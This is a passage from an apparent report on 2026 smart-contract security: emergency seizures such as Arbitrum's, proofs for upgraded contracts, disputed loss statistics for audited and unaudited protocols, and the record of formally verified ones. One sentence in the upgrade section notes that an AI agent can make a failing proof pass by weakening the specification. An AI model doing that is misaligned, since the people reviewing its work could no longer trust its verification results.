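Arbitrum reacted to the Kelp theft without a vote. About 58 hours after the theft, its Security Council seized 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the attacker. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council upgraded a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender. The council used this function to order a transfer from the attacker's address, then restored the old code, all in one transaction. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

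### The case for and against emergency powers

Supporters in Arbitrum's forum argued that the thief would have moved the money long before a full vote could finish. They also pointed out that the council had acted in public and left the final decision to a vote. Critics, some of whom approved of the seizure, asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. Arbitrum had published no criteria for when the council may act or who may request it. One critic noted that nine of the council's twelve members can change the chain's core contracts.

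BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) calls the seizure the right decision but warns that the same steps could move any asset on Arbitrum, because custom, not code, limits the council. Sui's rule change was narrower because it covered only two transactions. That limit protected other users from the change, but validators could still approve another exception.

Many users don't know that such powers exist. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with minor changes. VeChain, one of the chains on the list, objected that its validators enforce a blocklist the community voted for, which it considers different from a freeze controlled by a single key.

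Emergency measures also hurt bystanders. After the Kelp theft, Aave froze wrapped ether on five chains, although the attacker had used its markets on only two. BlockSec defends the decision, because anyone could have repeated the attack on the other three.

Elem and Talmon combine these considerations in a formula. If *m* is an emergency mechanism and *h* ranges over possible attacks, the expected cost is

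$$C_m + \sum_h p_h\,(T_m d_h + B_m)$$

Here *C* is the permanent cost of giving someone the power, *p* the probability of an attack, *T* the time needed to contain it, *d* the damage per minute and *B* the harm to bystanders. The formula makes the trade-off clear, but its numbers are hard to trust. It assumes that damage grows steadily, whereas Kelp lost everything in the first release. *C* is also estimated partly from the tone of forum posts, so a popular council gets a lower *C* than an unpopular one even if its keys are just as easy to steal.

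The powers also differ in how much harm they can do. Someone who steals a pause key can trap users' money but not take it, while someone who controls upgrades can do both. Drift's administrator could empty the protocol even without an upgrade. A careful design therefore lets a few people pause the protocol immediately but delays the use of every other power. Developers can specify and prove these restrictions like any other property, such as that no action by the guardian lowers a user's balance, or that every pause ends after a week unless a vote extends it.

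Proofs can also show whether an emergency power works. During the Balancer hack, the Sonic blockchain froze the account of a thief who had robbed a copy of Balancer there. The freeze blocked transactions from that account, but the thief used a signed permission to move the tokens from a second address. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money was lost this way. A prover asked to show that a frozen account's balance can't fall would have checked every function that moves tokens, including the one that accepts signed permissions.

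StakeWise, a protocol whose tokens were in the hacked Balancer pools, had a stronger power and recovered $20.7 million with it. It used its emergency multisig to destroy the thief's tokens and issue new ones to an address the project controlled. The team then started a vote to give up this power, which would protect holders from misuse but also rule out another rescue.

### Proving an upgraded contract

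The proofs by induction described earlier start from a newly deployed contract. After an upgrade, the starting point is instead whatever state *s*₀ the old code left behind. If *I* is the invariant and *m* is any correction the developers make to the records during the upgrade, they have to prove two things:

$$I(m(s_0)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(s) \Rightarrow I(f(s)) \ \text{ for every function } f \text{ of the new code}$$

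The first condition is easy to forget. Suppose Alice has already used a self-transfer in the faulty token to turn her 100 tokens into 150. Bob has 50, and the recorded total is still 150. The developers then install the correct transfer function and prove that it never changes the sum of the balances or the recorded total. The proof is valid, but the sum stays at 200 and the total at 150. The invariant holds only if the upgrade also corrects the records, for example by canceling Alice's extra 50 tokens.

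The second condition is easier to automate. Any project can run a prover on every change, as Diem's developers did. If an upgrade adds one function and leaves the rest of the code unchanged, developers only need to prove that the new function preserves the existing invariants. Euler's donation function would have failed that check.

A time delay before an upgrade lets outsiders check that the published source matches the proposed bytecode and rerun the proof themselves. But a team that replaces code within minutes to make an urgent repair will usually deploy unproved code. The team can reduce that risk by pausing the contract first and upgrading only once the proof is ready. This has become more practical now that AI agents can repair some proofs within hours.

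Whoever reviews the upgrade should also compare the old and new specifications, because a developer or an AI agent can make a failing proof pass by weakening the rule, and the prover will not flag the change.

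## Losses in audited, formally verified and unaudited protocols

Estimates of the cryptocurrency stolen in the first half of 2026 range from $0.94 billion to $1.25 billion. By the end of October, the estimate for the year had reached about $9.2 billion. Most of the increase came from one theft at the exchange Binance, which involved no bug in a smart contract.

### The jump in October 2026

Gattermayer and colleagues counted $939.9 million in losses from 135 incidents between January 1 and June 29. Hacken's figures for the first two quarters total $1,246.7 million. Most of the gap probably comes from a $282 million phishing theft from one person's wallet, which Hacken included. Gattermayer and colleagues concentrated on DeFi and can't have counted it. Apart from Kelp and Drift, their incidents with a known audit history total $144 million. Those without an audit and those with an unknown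 history total about $109 million each, so every group's total is too small to include the theft.

CertiK's figure of $9.2 billion in cryptocurrency losses for 2026 includes both exploits and phishing. October accounted for $6.5 billion of that, according to *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The previous nine months accounted for about $2.7 billion. Of October's losses, $3.03 billion was frozen or returned, leaving a net loss of $3.47 billion.

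Constantin summarizes Binance's account of the October 29 theft. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and with whom. In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

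On October 20, the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The dollar value of the Binance theft depends on the date used to price the coins. It was $6.36 billion at the time of the transfers, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), and $6.23 billion at the prices current when TRM Labs reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Estimates of the amount frozen range from $2.7 billion to about $3 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, which would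 shift the loss to the exchange without reducing the amount stolen.

Smaller thefts can be even harder to value. In June, the operator of a trading bot called JaredFromSubway claimed to have lost $15 million. Hacken used that number in its ranking but notes that the independently verified figure was about $7.5 million.

### Why the shares by cause disagree

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) analyzes 218 thefts from Rekt's archive, totaling $7.76 billion. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, attributes about half the losses to what he calls human-vector attacks, such as stolen keys and phishing. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* seems to contradict this, attributing 89% of DeFi losses in 2025 to flaws in the logic of individual protocols.

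| Source | Thefts covered | Share from keys, people and infrastructure | Share from contract bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | January 2022 to March 2026, including exchanges | 49.6% | Most of the other 50.4% |
| Hacken | Second quarter of 2026, including exchanges | 88.3% | About 11% |
| Immunefi | DeFi in 2025, without exchanges or fraud | 10.3% | 89% |

Most of the disagreement between Immunefi's and Beyer's figures disappears when both counts include exchanges. Immunefi reports that in 2025 DeFi protocols lost $680 million, about $70 million of it through infrastructure failures, and that exchanges lost more than $1.6 billion through such failures. Infrastructure failures therefore account for about $1.67 billion of the combined $2.28 billion, or 73%. Beyer's figure for human-vector attacks in the same year is 70.8%.

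A few huge thefts also strongly affect the percentages. Eight of the 218 thefts in Beyer's data account for half the money stolen. Adding the Binance theft would raise the human-vector share from 50% to 72%. In Hacken's data, Kelp and Drift make up about 75% of the quarter's losses. Without them, the operational share falls from 88% to 52%, and contract bugs account for most of the rest.

The categories are also uncertain. Beyer's abstract describes the 49.6% as private-key theft, phishing and social engineering, but his tables show that it also includes supply-chain and governance attacks. Private-key theft, phishing and social engineering alone account for 43.9%. The largest governance attack was at Beanstalk, where the attacker won a vote with tokens borrowed through a flash loan. A proof might have helped there, because a specification could have required voters to hold their tokens for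 longer than one transaction.

Beyer's treatment of Ronin causes an error in the other direction. The bridge lost $624 million, largely through stolen keys, yet his human-vector total for all of 2022 is $502 million. He must have counted Ronin in another category, even though his text uses it to illustrate the human-vector pattern. Moving it to the human-vector category would raise that category's overall share from 49.6% to about 58%.

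Hacken's operational category includes at least one theft that appears to have resulted from a coding error. TrustedVolumes lost $6.7 million because a missing access check let the attacker add their own signer for orders. Estimating how much money better contract code could have saved would require reclassifying such cases one by one.

Contract bugs caused most of the incidents Hacken counted in the second quarter of 2026, but a minority of the losses. The 44 contract exploits, out of 67 incidents, cost $87.7 million in total, an average of $2 million each. The 21 operational incidents averaged $32 million. For a protocol too small for attackers to spend months deceiving its staff, the number of incidents is probably a better guide to risk than the amount stolen. Hacken found no forensic evidence that AI had enabled any of the quarter's contract exploits.

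### Fewer losses from familiar bugs

In Immunefi's data, DeFi losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. The median loss per incident fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. Flash-loan attacks caused 54% of losses in 2020 but less than 1% in 2025. Immunefi attributes this drop to better price oracles and designs that account for this type of manipulation.

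Losses from reentrancy have also fallen. Hacken recorded two reentrancy thefts in the second quarter of 2026, totaling $70,000. The quarter's largest loss from a contract bug alone was $18.4 million at Rhea Finance, where a circular route of trades bypassed a check on what a swap should pay out.

Unlike reentrancy, a bug such as Rhea's has no definition that works for any contract. To check for it, someone first has to define a valid route and a fair result, so the remaining bugs take more specification work.

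The decline from 2022 is not a reliable trend for DeFi as a whole. Hacken puts DeFi losses in the second quarter of 2026 at $751 million, more than Immunefi's figure for all of 2025. Kelp and Drift accounted for most of the second-quarter losses.

### Audited victims and the missing denominator

Zhou and colleagues found in their 2022 survey that attackers had attacked 4.1% of audited protocols and 15.5% of unaudited ones. Unlike most studies of thefts, this comparison includes protocols that nobody had attacked. But it doesn't prove that audits caused the difference, because teams that pay for an audit may also hire better programmers and write more tests. If audited protocols hold more money and attract more capable thieves, the comparison would instead make audits look less effective than they are.

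In Beyer's data, 105 of the 218 victims (48%) had at least one public audit, and they lost 55% of the money. That sounds damning, but the percentages mean little without knowing how many protocols had audits in the first place. Suppose there are 1,000 protocols and 800 of them have had an audit. At the rates found by Zhou and colleagues, the result would be:

| | Protocols | Share attacked | Victims |
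|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 800 | 4.1% | 33 |
| Unaudited | 200 | 15.5% | 31 |

Just over half the victims would have been audited, even though an audited protocol was only about a quarter as likely to be a victim as an unaudited one. Beyer's 48% is therefore compatible with audits being very useful.

His record of which projects had been audited also looks incomplete. A list of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects includes losses as small as $80 million but omits the larger thefts from Cetus and Balancer, which had both been audited several times. If his total includes both thefts but his audited group does not, adding them to that group would raise its share of losses from 55% to about 60%.

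Beyer argues that audits are not to blame for most of these losses because nine of the twelve largest had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. The count should be six, because by elimination Beyer's nine include three attacks whose causes were within that scope. One was a reentrancy theft at the lending protocol Rari, which exploited the kind of bug an audit should find. The others used a forged Merkle proof that the code of BNB Smart Chain's bridge wrongly accepted, and borrowed votes at Beanstalk.

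Beyer also compared the thefts with 23,818 findings from 22 audit firms. Logic errors, code quality and input validation accounted for 37.6% of the findings but only 3.8% of the losses. Auditors may spend their time on the wrong problems, or developers may fix the bugs auditors find, so that few of them lead to a theft. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because a bug fixed before deployment never appears in a list of thefts.

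### What the auditors had actually reviewed

Gattermayer and colleagues checked whether each theft went through something that an auditor had examined. They read every public audit report they could find and counted a theft as in scope if at least one review had confirmed or probable coverage of the affected code. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells audits.

| Audit history | Incidents | Reported loss |
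|---|---|---|
| Attack inside the scope of an audit | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Attack outside the scope of every identified audit | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Audit found, but scope unresolved | 2 | $5.1 million |
| No audit found | 35 | $109.2 million |
| Unknown | 32 | $109.5 million |

Among the 68 incidents with an audit history, thefts outside the audit's scope made up 68% of incidents and 94% of losses. Without Kelp and Drift, their share of losses falls to 72% and their average loss is $2.4 million, not much more than the $1.8 million average for thefts within scope.

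"Outside the scope" covers both stolen keys and contract code that nobody had reviewed. At Resolv, the attack went from a GitHub account through cloud infrastructure to the authority to create tokens. A proof about the token contract would have been little help unless the contract limited that authority. But the category also includes contracts that developers deployed after an audit, and a prover could have checked those. The study doesn't break down the losses between the two.

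This group includes old contracts, which are easily overlooked because later audits and monitoring usually concentrate on a project's current version, even though the old one may still hold money. Hacken reports that the exchange Raydium retired some contracts and disabled deposits on its website, but anyone could still call the deposit functions directly, and attackers took $1.34 million. Thetanuts lost $2.1 million through a faulty calculation in an old vault whose logic nobody had reviewed since the original audit.

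For the 20 in-scope thefts, the closest relevant audit was 3 to 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. Makina and Ekubo both lost money less than six months after a review, and in each case the researchers identified the exact version the auditors had examined. Recent audits can therefore miss exploitable bugs, but 20 cases are too few to show how risk changes with an audit's age.

The 68% figure also can't measure how well audits work. Suppose half of all exploitable flaws lie in code that auditors review and half lie elsewhere, and thieves exploit every remaining flaw. If auditors removed half the flaws they could have found, then

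$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25} = 67\%$$

of thefts would be outside the scope, almost exactly the observed share. But if two thirds of the flaws had been elsewhere from the start, the same result would mean that auditors had removed none at all. Gattermayer and colleagues accordingly make no claim about effectiveness.

A better comparison would need every protocol's history, including those that lost nothing. For a group *g* of protocols, one could then calculate

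$$\text{loss rate}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} \text{money stolen from } i}{\sum_{i \in g} \text{average money held by } i \times \text{years observed}}$$

A protocol would count as audited from the time it deployed reviewed code until it deployed unreviewed changes. This would account for the money available to steal and the time attackers had to steal it. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the audit from differences between the teams.

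Immunefi calculates a similar rate for whole blockchains. In 2025, it was about 0.42% for Ethereum and Solana and 0.33% for BNB Smart Chain. Someone with $10,000 spread across Ethereum's DeFi protocols in proportion to their size would have lost about $42 on average. However, when a theft spans several chains, Immunefi counts the full loss for each one, so Balancer's loss appears in the rates of six chains but only once in the industry total. Immunefi doesn't break these rates down by audit status, so they don't show whether audits help.

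### The record of formally verified protocols

There appears to be no public dataset comparing losses at formally verified protocols with losses elsewhere. Beyer and Gattermayer and colleagues record audits but don't separate out projects with proofs. Even a field marked "formally verified" would be of little use unless it named the contracts and properties. The major published projects show why:

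| Protocol | What people checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO | The effect of each function; later, that all Dai equals all debt | Certora's prover found an exception to the equation. No money was at risk. |
| Compound V3 | How the code treats collateral | The prover found that the code ignored some assets. |
| Aave | Properties of its V3 token | The proofs did not cover the lending markets, where the Kelp theft left about $177 million in bad debt. |
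| Balancer v2 | That nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets | The property held while an attacker took $121.1 million. |
| Balancer v3 | That swapping back and forth never makes a profit, in a simplified pool | Certora proved it. Auditors reported three other bugs that could have emptied the Vault. |
| Euler v2 | That a user's health changes only with their balances or prices | Certora proved it, after the first version had lost about $197 million. |
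| Suilend | That healthy loans stay healthy and liquidations improve the others | The work exposed a flaw in the liquidation bonus. Certora proved the properties after a fix. |
| Uniswap, Compound and Morpho | That core contracts' bytecode matches a specification | AI agents completed the proofs in 2026, too recently for a useful loss record. |

None of the losses in this table occurred because a proved property turned out to be false. The Dai equation was false, but nobody had proved it.

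This is good evidence that the theorems held in practice, but weak evidence that verified protocols are safer. Companies are more likely to publicize a successful proof than an abandoned one. Projects that can afford months of verification also tend to have money for audits and experienced developers, so a low loss rate would not show how much the proofs contributed.

The small number of verified protocols also makes their theft rate hard to estimate. If one of eight verified protocols had suffered a major theft, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 0.3% to 53%. That range includes the rates Zhou and colleagues found for both audited and unaudited protocols. If verification halved the 4.1% rate for audited protocols, a study would need about 1,100 verified protocols and as many audited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the groups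 were otherwise alike.

Until there is enough data to compare loss rates reliably, individual thefts are more informative. Investigators can compare each theft with the exact theorem and the bytecode it covered, and determine whether the property failed or the attacker exploited something it didn't cover. This requires projects to publish both the theorem and the bytecode before an attack.
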